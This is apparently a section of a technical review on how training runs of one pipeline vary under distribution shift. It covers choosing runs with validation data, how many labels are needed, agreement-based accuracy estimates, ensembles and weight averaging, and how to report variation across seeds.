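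The artificial tasks also involve an unusually simple shift. Every city and person in the tests had appeared in training, and only the combinations were new. A new scanner or accent changes the inputs themselves, and there may be no single correct map for handling them. Even in the city task, copied representations raised most recipients only to between 0.27 and 0.35, far below the 0.90 that the true coordinates gave. Yang and Park tested only transformers that read sequences of tokens, so it is unknown whether copying a better run's internal states would help an image classifier at a new hospital.

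## Choosing among runs with in-distribution or shifted validation data

A developer who has trained several runs of one pipeline usually deploys only one. How much the choice matters depends on how far the runs differ on the target data, meaning data from the population where the model will work, and on how well the validation data reveal those differences. Suppose the developer picks the run with the highest validation score. If validation scores and true accuracies on the target data follow a joint normal distribution across runs, the expected gain over an average run is

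gain = i · r · σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the runs' true accuracy on the target data, and r is the correlation between validation score and true accuracy. The factor i is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, where n is the number of runs. It is 1.54 for ten runs and 2.51 for 100, so training ten times as many runs raises the gain by only about 60%.

If validation accuracy correlated perfectly with accuracy under shift (r = 1), using it to choose among ten runs would gain about 0.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch, 10 points at Camelyon17's test hospital and 26 points on the subject-object swaps in HANS. Even perfect validation data can't help much if the runs have nearly the same accuracy under shift. A weak correlation may still be useful when the runs differ widely, since r = 0.3 would gain about 3 points at the test hospital.

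### In-distribution validation

If the target data come from the training distribution, only noise keeps r below 1, and r equals the standard deviation of true accuracy divided by that of the observed scores. In Jordan's MRPC experiment with two sizes of BERT, this ratio was 0.26 for the smaller model and 0.93 for the larger. If the validation data measured accuracy as precisely as the test data, picking the best of ten runs would gain less than 0.1 point for the smaller model and about 3 points for the larger.

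Jordan calls the larger model's instability pathological and cites research that suggests remedies, such as raising the learning rate gradually at the start and training for longer at a lower rate. A developer who fixes the instability has less to gain from choosing among runs.

The observed spread in in-distribution accuracy among Jordan's long CIFAR-10 runs was almost all noise. Even if true in-distribution accuracy determined shifted accuracy exactly, the observed score would have a correlation of only 0.22 with shifted accuracy. Raising that to 0.9 would take more than 800,000 test images. So the linear trend between in-distribution and shifted accuracy can hold perfectly across thousands of different models and still be of little use for choosing among runs of one pipeline.

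The relationship is also imperfect in practice. Among the six speech recognisers, and again among the four retinal graders, the run that did best on one kind of data did worst on the other.

Developers also use validation data to decide which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through a run) to keep. Zhou and colleagues examined this practice with their language-inference models. For each seed, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the checkpoints' accuracies on two test sets, then averaged over seeds. The average was above 0.95 between standard test sets, such as MNLI and SNLI, but low between standard and analysis sets, especially for the stress tests on word overlap and numbers. Choosing a checkpoint by its MNLI accuracy is therefore a poor way to get one that handles numbers well.

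Part of the high correlation between standard sets probably arises because models improve generally during training, so early checkpoints rank near the bottom on all of them. The correlation is weaker evidence about the order of the last few checkpoints, which are usually the candidates. The results also concern checkpoints within a run, so they are only indirect evidence about how to choose between finished runs.

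Yang and Park's 278 pretrained transformers provide a more direct test. After fine-tuning, 15 of them (5.4%) scored at least 0.30 on the mixed-region questions. Only two of those 15 were among the 27 runs with the lowest pretraining loss, and 27 runs chosen at random would include at least two of these high scorers 43% of the time. Across all 278 runs, however, lower loss was associated with higher scores (correlation −0.41). A developer who picked the run with the lowest loss could expect it to score somewhat better than average, but probably not among the best.

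Some other signals that require no shifted data did better. One was how accurately a linear formula could recover the new task's answer from a run before fine-tuning. The 27 runs that scored highest on this measure included seven of the 15 good ones. This is clearly better than chance, but the evidence that it is better than selecting by loss is weaker, since the 95% interval for the difference between the two success rates runs from −4 to 41 percentage points.

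Yang and Park found in-distribution accuracy more informative when they measured it before all the runs had learned the task. After the first 4% of fine-tuning, accuracy on the unmixed questions ranked the runs roughly by how well they generalised. The penalty on changes to internal states kept poor runs from fitting the task, so final in-distribution accuracy then separated the runs that generalised from the rest with an AUROC of 0.95.

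This suggests that a developer should compare runs on how easily they learn as well as on their final scores. But the evidence comes from one artificial task in which the shift changes only the combinations of cities. The penalty also changes the model, so a run that does well with the penalty may do less well after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Validation data from another shift

Camelyon17 includes a validation hospital that supplied neither training nor test images, so developers can choose the runs that are most accurate there and hope that they also do better at the test hospital. Accuracy across the ten baseline runs had a standard deviation of 3.1 points at the validation hospital, about half the standard deviation at the test hospital. The benchmark's designers plotted the two accuracies against each other and concluded that some runs do well everywhere, but that developers cannot reliably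 identify them from the training and validation data.

The plot exaggerates the contrast between the two hospitals. The designers stopped each run when its accuracy at the validation hospital was highest, which pushes those scores up and closer together. Ten runs are also too few to measure the relationship precisely. Even if the two accuracies were unrelated, one in 20 sets of ten runs would show a correlation beyond ±0.63 by chance.

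The same data would have misled a developer choosing between training methods. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over ten runs.

| Method | Training hospitals | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.2 | 84.9 | 70.3 |
| Group DRO | 93.7 | 85.5 | 68.4 |
| IRM | 91.6 | 86.2 | 64.2 |
| CORAL | 95.4 | 86.2 | 59.5 |

Ordinary training came last at the validation hospital and first at the test hospital. The differences at the validation hospital are small enough to be due to chance, but the 10.8-point gap between ordinary training and CORAL at the test hospital is too large for that, and it could not have been predicted from the validation results.

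Miller and colleagues compared rules for when to stop training on Camelyon17. They averaged each model's accuracy over ten seeds. The R² of the linear fit was 0.39 when they trained every model to convergence, 0.77 when they stopped each run at its best accuracy on in-distribution validation data, and 0.46 when they stopped each run at its best accuracy on the validation hospital.

R² measures how closely the points follow a line, so these figures do not mean that stopping points chosen with in-distribution data are better. Lowering every model's test accuracy by the same amount on the probit scale would leave R² unchanged. A stopping rule could also improve every model and still have a low R² if the improvements differed in size.

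For accuracy itself, however, the WILDS baseline results favor shifted validation data. Runs averaged 4.5 points higher at the test hospital when the settings and stopping point were chosen using data from the validation hospital rather than the training hospitals. Given the spread between runs, the standard error of this difference is about 2.5 points, so the advantage is likely but not certain. Miller's R² values also provide little evidence about choosing between seeds, because each point in those plots is an average over ten seeds.

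On some other benchmarks, in-distribution validation data have worked better for choosing models. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared selection rules on DomainBed, a collection of image benchmarks in which each domain is a different source or style, such as photographs or cartoons. Models chosen by their accuracy on held-out images from the training domains were more accurate on the new domain than models chosen by their accuracy on a domain left out of training. On the WILDS benchmarks, however, validation data from outside the training distribution worked as well as in-distribution data or better.

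The disagreement may be partly because many WILDS benchmarks have more domains than DomainBed, and those domains differ less from one another. Accuracy on held-out cartoons may be a poor guide to accuracy on photographs, whereas accuracy on 32 wildlife cameras should be a reasonable guide to accuracy on 48 others chosen at random from the same collection. Camelyon17 is an exception within WILDS because it has only one validation hospital, and its designers chose the test hospital for the distinctive appearance of its images.

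In DomainBed's version of leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, the developer trains with each domain left out in turn, picks the settings with the best average result, and then trains a new model on all the domains. This final model has not been tested on shifted data. If runs with the same settings differ widely, it may perform poorly under shift even though its settings did well on average.

The linear trend, which Salaudeen and colleagues found on most of the leading shifted datasets, may also favour in-distribution selection on popular benchmarks.

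Similarity between the validation shift and the target shift seems to matter most when choosing among runs. Among the eight robust ResNet-18 runs, those that did better on one set of corrupted photographs also did better on another set with similar corruptions. But among Jordan's ImageNet runs, an advantage on sketches did not carry over to objects in unusual positions. A hospital that expects a new scanner would therefore do better to validate on images from another scanner than on an unrelated robustness test.

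### A labelled sample from the target population

Labels from the target population remove the need to guess which other shift resembles the target shift. Among the varied classifiers that Teney and colleagues trained on frozen Camelyon17 features, the best at the validation hospital was typically not the best at the test hospital. But when they set aside 1% of the test patches, fewer than 1,000, accuracy on this sample had a 99.87% correlation with accuracy on the test set.

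A correlation this high depends on how different the classifiers were. It implies that the spread of their scores was about 20 times the sampling noise. If two classifiers disagree on 20% of patches, using a sample of 850 patches adds noise of about 1.1 points to each score, so the spread would have to be about 20 points. With the same noise, the correlation would still be about 0.99 for runs with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, as in the WILDS baseline, but only about 0.2 for runs as similar as Jordan's were on ImageNet-Sketch.

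The small sample also came from the same ten slides as the rest of the test set, so the result does not show which classifier would be best for future patients.

The number of labels needed to compare two runs depends on how often exactly one of them is right. Suppose the first run alone is right on 10% of cases and the second alone on 5%. The gap in accuracy, δ, is then 0.05, and the share of cases on which exactly one is right, d, is 0.15. On each case, the first run's score minus the second's is 1, −1 or 0, with mean δ and variance d − δ². To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent cases must be about

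n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (d − δ²) / δ²,

which is 7.84 × 0.1475 / 0.0025, or about 460. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Gap in accuracy | Cases on which exactly one run is right | Independent cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25% | 190 |
| 5 points | 15% | 460 |
| 5 points | 30% | 930 |
| 2 points | 15% | 2,900 |
| 1 point | 15% | 11,800 |

Testing both runs on the same cases requires much less labelling. If the runs had accuracies of 80% and 75% and the hospital tested each on different patients, it would need about 1,090 cases per run to confirm the gap. Small gaps take many cases to confirm even when both runs are tested on the same ones. For the two hospital runs that were three points apart and disagreed on 65 of 300 images, it would take about 1,900 images.

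A developer who only needs to pick one run can manage with fewer labels than one who wants to prove that it is better. In the example with a five-point gap, the better run would lead in about nine out of ten samples of 100 cases. A wrong choice is most likely when the gap is small, but it also sacrifices less accuracy then. Comparing many runs requires more labels, because the chance that some poor run comes out ahead by luck is higher.

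These counts assume independent cases, and clustering raises them. If the cases are patches from tissue slides, the relevant intra-cluster correlation is that of the differences between the two runs. If that correlation is 0.05 and each slide supplies 20 patches, the design effect is 1.95, so the developer needs about 900 patches from 45 slides instead of 460 independent patches. With 100 patches per slide, 28 slides would be enough, but the developer would have to label about 2,800 patches. Ten slides would be too few however many patches each supplied, because their effective sample size can't exceed 10/0.05, or 200.

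A developer could also train on the labelled cases. Adding one slide from Camelyon17's test hospital to the training set raised average accuracy by about 12 points, compared with about 9 for picking the best of the ten original runs. The runs trained with the extra slide still differed widely, so a developer with enough labelled slides could use some for training and others to choose among the runs.

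### Why the chosen run needs a separate test

The best score among many runs is usually too high an estimate of that run's accuracy, because the highest scorer tends to be lucky as well as good. Under the same normal assumption as before, the expected overestimate is

i · (variance of the noise) / (standard deviation of the observed scores).

For the smaller BERT on MRPC, the best of ten runs would lead the average by about 1.2 points on the validation data, of which about 1.1 would be luck. For the larger BERT, the lead would be about 3.4 points, of which only 0.5 would be luck.

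The same problem arises with labels from the target population. Suppose ten runs are equally accurate at a new hospital, and the developer tests them on 300 images, so that each score has a standard error of 1.9 points. The highest score would exceed the true accuracy by about 3 points on average. With 100 runs, the excess would be almost 5 points, which would look like a real improvement to the hospital.

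The developer can remove this bias by choosing a run on one labelled sample and reporting its accuracy on a second. For tissue images, the two samples should come from different patients. If the developer tries another run because the result on the second sample was disappointing, that sample has become validation data, and an unbiased estimate requires a third. A claim about hospitals in general would require final tests at several hospitals whose data were used neither for training nor for choosing the run.

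### Agreement between runs on unlabelled data

Hospitals often have many images from their own scanners but few labels. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate accuracy from agreement, the share of inputs to which two models give the same answer:

agr_D(f₁, f₂) = Pr[f₁(x) = f₂(x)], with x drawn from D.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that researchers were already using agreement on unlabelled data to select two-class models about two decades earlier.

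*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that, across many datasets and neural networks, when accuracy under shift was linear in in-distribution accuracy, agreement under shift was also linear in in-distribution agreement, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A developer can therefore measure agreement on both distributions without labels from the shifted one, fit the line on the probit scale, and use it to predict accuracy under shift from in-distribution accuracy.

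For example, suppose one pair of networks agrees on 95% of in-distribution inputs and 87.5% of shifted ones, and another pair on 90% and 81.5%. After a probit transform of these rates, the line through the two points has a slope of about 0.7 and an intercept near zero. A network with 92% in-distribution accuracy should then score about 84% on the shifted data.

The method predicted shifted accuracy better than earlier methods, but in this form it cannot choose among runs with equal in-distribution accuracy. It uses one fixed line to predict shifted accuracy from in-distribution accuracy, so two such runs get the same prediction even if one is far better on the new data. When in-distribution accuracies differ slightly, it predicts higher shifted accuracy for the run with higher in-distribution accuracy, provided the line's slope is positive.

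The method also depends on the linear trend. The paper does not claim the pattern is universal and recommends checking that agreement follows a line before relying on the prediction. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), which adapts the method to large pretrained models, lists Camelyon17 and the question-answering dataset SearchQA as cases where the accuracy trend fails.

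The recommended check may not catch every failure. In the experiments in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, disagreement followed a line on tumour images from a new hospital, but error did not. The 2024 survey describes another case, in which researchers regrouped images by how much blue they contained. This changed the balance between rare and dominant features, and their theory predicted that agreement would no longer match accuracy.

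A more direct way to compare runs would be to see how often each one agrees with the others on the target data. Consider a two-class task on which the runs have an average accuracy of ā and make independent errors. A run with accuracy a agrees with a typical other run on a share

a · ā + (1 − a)(1 − ā)

of the inputs. This share rises with a if ā is above one half and falls if it is below. At Camelyon17's test hospital, where average accuracy is about 70%, a run with 79% accuracy would agree with the others on 62% of patches and one with 60% accuracy on 54%. The more accurate run would stand out.

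On the subject-object swaps in HANS, the same rule would pick the wrong run. Average accuracy there is 19%, so a run that gets every pair wrong would agree with the others on 81% of pairs. The best run, with 66% accuracy, would agree on only 40%. Most runs follow the word-overlap shortcut, so a run that also follows it agrees with the others more often. The survey describes a method that uses a majority vote of auxiliary models to estimate accuracy and flag likely mistakes, and it has the same weakness when most of those models share a shortcut.

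The percentages are only illustrative, because real runs do not make independent errors. Shared errors are a particular concern when all the runs start from the same pretrained model, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with reward models.

Disagreement is more useful for deciding which cases to label. If two runs give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so labeling that case cannot change which run is ahead. In the example with a five-point gap, if the task has two classes, the runs disagree on only 15% of the 460 cases. An expert could label just those 69 or so cases and compare the runs as precisely as if all 460 had labels. With more than two classes, both runs can be wrong in different ways, so the expert would have to label somewhat more. Labels for only the cases where the runs disagree would not give either run's overall accuracy, which requires a random sample.

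## Combining runs and reporting their spread

A developer who can't tell which run will do best on new data can average the predictions or the weights of several runs. The resulting model depends less on any single seed. How much this helps under shift depends on which mistakes the runs share.

### Averaging predictions

An ensemble passes each input to all M runs and averages their outputs. Ramé and colleagues show that its expected squared error is

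bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) · covariance.

The bias and variance are those of a single run, and the covariance measures how much two runs deviate together from the average prediction. If runs of one pipeline differ only in independent seeds, their deviations are independent, so the covariance is zero. Any mistake that all runs make, such as a structural failure, then counts as bias. Adding runs to an ensemble can reduce error that varies with the seed, but it does not reduce bias.

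If M runs have errors of similar size with an average correlation of ρ, their ensemble's mean squared error is ρ + (1 − ρ)/M times that of a single run. In *Weight Averaging at Small Budgets Confounds Formula-Labeled Pretraining in Microstructure-Property Regression* (2026), five networks predicted the conductivity of materials. Their typical errors ranged from 0.052 to 0.071, but ρ was 0.994, so the ensemble's mean squared error was 99.5% of a single run's. Each network was a running average of its weights during training, and the initial weights, which all five shared, still dominated that average.

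Weights that look unrelated can compute nearly the same function. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compared 15 seeds of a model that predicts brain activity. Fine-tuning changed the weights in almost perpendicular directions across seeds, yet the resulting changes in predictions had a correlation of 0.93. Combining seeds gave almost no gain, but combining different underlying models helped.

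Ensembles of language models pretrained from scratch gain more. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their seeds had a lower loss than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. The researchers also trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement. These losses are in-distribution, so they don't measure how much an ensemble would help under shift.

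### Averaging weights

An ensemble of M runs costs M times as much to use as one run. Averaging the weights instead gives a single network,

f(x, θ̄), with θ̄ = (θ₁ + … + θ_M)/M.

Ramé and colleagues show that a weight-averaged model's output differs from the ensemble's by an amount proportional to the square of the largest distance between any run's weights and the average weights. When the runs' weights are close together, averaging them therefore approximates averaging the runs' predictions, with less compute.

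When two networks' weights are far apart, their average can fall on a barrier between two basins of low loss, where the network may not work at all. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which two ImageNet networks started from the same random weights but saw the data in different orders. Averaging their weights gave a network that did no better than guessing, but averaging did no harm if the two runs shared the first part of training. Reordering neurons to align separately trained networks does not reliably fix the problem. *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning* (2025) reports that accuracy still fell below that of the individual networks.

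Runs fine-tuned from the same pretrained model usually end up in the same loss basin, so their weights are natural candidates for averaging. But the BERT runs tested on HANS fell into two basins even though they also started from one pretrained model, so a developer should check the averaged network on held-out data.

### Model soups and diverse weight averaging

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, on ImageNet 72 times. They varied the learning rate, augmentation and other settings, so the runs were not repeats of one pipeline. A "uniform soup" averages the weights of all the models. A "greedy soup" starts with the model that has the highest validation accuracy and tries adding the others to the average in descending order of accuracy, keeping each one only if the averaged model's validation accuracy does not fall. The table gives accuracy in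 per cent.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.4 | 47.8 |
| Second-best single model | 79.9 | 43.9 |
| Uniform soup | 80.0 | 51.5 |
| Greedy soup | 81.0 | 50.8 |
| Ensemble of predictions | 81.2 | 50.8 |

The two best single models differed by half a point on ImageNet and by four points under shift. Both soups beat them under shift, and the greedy soup used only five of the 72 models.

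*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) found that an ensemble's in-distribution performance mostly predicts its performance under shift, and that a single larger network can match it. The uniform soup doesn't fit this pattern, since it was slightly worse than the best single model on ImageNet but 3.6 points better under shift. Fine-tuning can reduce the robustness gained in pretraining, and averaging weights may restore some of it.

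Ramé and colleagues tested diverse weight averaging on DomainBed by averaging the weights of 20 runs that started from the same weights but used moderately different settings. Across the five datasets, average accuracy on the unseen domain rose from 64.6% to 66.8%, compared with 67.1% for an ensemble of the same runs. On wildlife photographs, a few bad runs reduced the averaged model's accuracy. Leaving out runs that lowered validation accuracy raised the result from 48.9% to 50.5%.

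The effect of combining runs on the spread is less certain. On artistic images of household objects, the standard deviation across three data splits fell from 1.3 to 0.2 points with ordinary training and from 0.4 to 0.2 with CORAL, but only from 0.7 to 0.6 when the runs trained on blended images.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) measures the reduction in spread more directly, using a small network trained to help CLIP recognise images that belong to none of its known classes. Across 15 seeds, the false-alarm rate ranged from 21% to 28%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Averaging the scores of five networks reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 points, and averaging 12 reduced it to below 0.2. If these groups came from the same 15 networks, any two groups of 12 would share at least nine members, so the last figure would understate the spread between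 independently trained ensembles. The gain in average performance is clearer, because the five-network ensemble chosen in advance had a false-alarm rate of 18.9%, lower than any single network's.

*Reducing Variability of Multiple Instance Learning Methods for Digital Pathology* (2025) merged models that classify whole tissue slides. Across ten seeds, the merged models had the smallest standard deviation of the methods compared. They performed at least as well as an ensemble, with almost seven times less training and a tenth of the running time. Merging three of the ten models gave most of the benefit.

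More variety among the models can help further. In *Self-Soupervision* (2026), the models also differed in an extra stage of training without labels. Averaging their weights gave 0.9 points higher accuracy on two sets of corrupted images than averaging the weights of models trained only with labels.

### Three shortcut runs out of five

*Shifts* (2021), a collection of datasets with real distribution shifts, makes the common argument that ensembles help because each run relies on different spurious cues, so the runs' mistakes partly cancel. The argument fails if most runs rely on the same cue.

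Suppose five runs classify examples on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. Three runs follow the shortcut and get every example wrong, while the other two get every example right. Average accuracy is 40%, but a majority vote scores 0%. If only two runs followed the shortcut, average accuracy would be 60% and the vote would score 100%.

Suppose that 40% of all runs follow the shortcut. A vote among five random runs fails 32% of the time, compared with 40% for one run, so it reduces the spread only slightly. A vote among 25 runs fails 15% of the time. But if 60% of runs follow the shortcut, the vote fails 68% of the time with five runs and 85% with 25. Adding runs makes the result more predictable in both cases, but it lowers the failure rate only when fewer than half of all runs follow the shortcut.

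Averaging probabilities can give a different result from voting. If the three shortcut runs assign the right answer a probability of 0.4 and the other two assign it 0.95, the average is 0.62, and the ensemble is right.

*How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) explains that a majority vote can have at most twice the average error rate of its members. The vote is wrong only where at least half the members are wrong, so their average error rate must be at least half the vote's. *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) proves that the vote is no worse than the average member under a condition called competence, which roughly requires large majorities to be right more often than they are wrong. This condition holds widely in practice, but the BERT runs probably violate it on the subject-object swaps in HANS. Their accuracy averaged 19% there, so a majority of them could be right on at most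 38% of the pairs, and a vote among all 100 would probably score close to zero.

### How precisely a few runs measure the spread

Whether developers combine runs or choose one, readers need to know how much the results depend on the seed. For roughly normal scores, a standard deviation estimated from k runs has a relative error of about 1/√(2(k − 1)). The table also gives the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate.

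| Runs | Approximate relative error | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate |
| 5 | 35% | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 30 | 13% | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| 100 | 7% | 0.9 to 1.2 |

The sample standard deviation across runs is too low on average, by 11% for three runs and 3% for ten. To show at the 5% level that one method varies less than another, the larger standard deviation must be more than about 2 times the smaller with ten runs per method, and more than about 6 times with three.

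Koh and colleagues ask for leaderboard entries to use ten seeds for Camelyon17 and three for the other WILDS datasets, because accuracy at Camelyon17's test hospital varies so much between runs. The standard deviation there was 6.4 points, so the standard error is 3.7 points for an average over three runs and 2.0 points for an average over ten. For the wildlife photographs, the standard deviation of the main score was 1.3 points, so an average over three runs has a standard error of about 0.8.

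The extra runs can change a conclusion. Ordinary training beat CORAL by 10.8 points at the test hospital. With ten runs of each, the standard error of this difference is 3.2 points, so the gap is clearly significant. If there were only three runs of each, the standard error would be about 5.8 points and the gap would not quite be significant.

### When a gap exceeds seed variation

Papers often compare one run of a new system with one run of an old one. If both systems have the same average score and a standard deviation of σ across seeds, the gap between two independent runs has a variance of σ² + σ² and a standard deviation of √2 · σ. For normal scores, 95% of such gaps are smaller than

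1.96 · √2 · σ ≈ 2.77σ.

Medical researchers use the same multiple, 2.77σ, to judge repeated measurements, such as those of the cornea in *Repeatability of anterior segment measurements by optical coherence tomography*. At Camelyon17's test hospital, the threshold is almost 18 points for single runs. It falls to 2.77σ/√k when comparing averages of k runs each.

A gap below the threshold doesn't show that two systems are equal. If the true difference is exactly 2.77σ, two single runs will exceed the threshold only about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, a researcher needs about

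k = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/d² ≈ 15.7σ²/d²

runs of each system.

Ginjala and colleagues used these rules to draw up a table of seed budgets for their speech recogniser. The table covers the gap between the error rates of the worst- and best-served groups, relative to the overall error rate, and the ratio of those two groups' error rates.

| Measure | Standard deviation across six seeds | Threshold for two single runs | Runs per system to detect a difference of 0.5 |
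|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, gap | 0.108 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Ethnicity, ratio | 0.278 | 0.77 | 5 |
| Gender, ratio | 0.193 | 0.53 | 3 |
| Accent, ratio | 1.219 | 3.38 | 94 |

Ginjala and colleagues consider these figures accurate only to an order of magnitude, and take 94 runs to mean "more than anyone will train". The number of runs needed also depends on the training data. With 960 hours of recordings instead of 460, the number needed for the ethnicity ratio fell from five to one, so researchers can't rely on a number estimated in another setting.

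The factor of 2.77 is also correct only if σ is known. If σ is estimated from only six runs, the factor should be about 3.6, and from three runs about 6.1. One run per system is enough only if someone has already measured the spread.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe repeated seeds as a control condition because they show what happens when the researcher changes nothing. The control has to repeat the stage of training that causes the variation. In Yang and Park's experiment with randomly chosen pretrained models, the pretraining seed explained 74% of the variance. Averaging the scores of ten fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model would still leave about 77% of the variance.

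### When runs fall into two groups

Very different sets of scores can give the same mean and error bar, so readers may wrongly assume that most runs scored near the mean. In *GRAIN*, Bui, Yao and Wang (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on medical questions with ten seeds and reported an accuracy of 46.05 ± 19.00%. Those figures could come from five runs at 64% and five at 28%, eight runs at 55% and two at 10%, or ten runs spread evenly from 18% to 74%. A developer would respond differently to each pattern, and might discard the two failed runs in the second. Bui and colleagues mark results that include a collapsed run and plot individual scores for some models. The best and worst runs on this task differ by more than 50 points, which rules out the first two patterns.

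Means can also hide which method usually scores better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares two ways of making a released model harder to retrain for harmful uses. In one test, where lower scores are better, RepNoise scored 9.6, 46.2 and 42.2 with three seeds, and BECON scored 34.3, 33.1 and 32.9. The means are almost equal, at 32.7 and 33.4, but RepNoise was far better with the first seed, the only one used in the paper's main comparison, and 9 to 13 points worse with the other two.

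Rankings can change with the seed even without such extreme results. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tested variants of a tool for finding interpretable features inside language models. The best variant was the same for all three training seeds on only nine of 34 measures.

### What to publish

Reporting each run's scores on both in-distribution and shifted data would let readers see groups, collapsed runs and reversals that they can't see from a mean. The scores for three or ten runs fit in a single row of a table.

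Zhou and colleagues recommend also publishing the two parts of the variance, one from single examples and one from the covariance between examples. Readers can use the single-example part to compare how stable different models' individual answers are. A large covariance part can come from a shortcut or from related test examples, so readers also need to know how the examples are grouped. They still need each run's score, because runs that fall into two separate groups can have the same covariance as runs that are spread smoothly.

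Runs' spread still needs to be reported when checkpoints are selected better. Zhou and colleagues used 80% of each analysis set to choose checkpoints and tested on the rest. On HANS, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation barely fell, from 1.57 to 1.51 points. On the word-overlap stress test, the standard deviation rose from 0.88 to 2.70 points.

The most useful record is a table showing whether each run got each test example right, and which slide, speaker or template the example came from. For ten runs and 10,000 examples, the right-or-wrong entries take up about 12 kilobytes. Other researchers could use them to calculate both parts of the variance, resample whole clusters and test how well a majority vote would do, without retraining a model.
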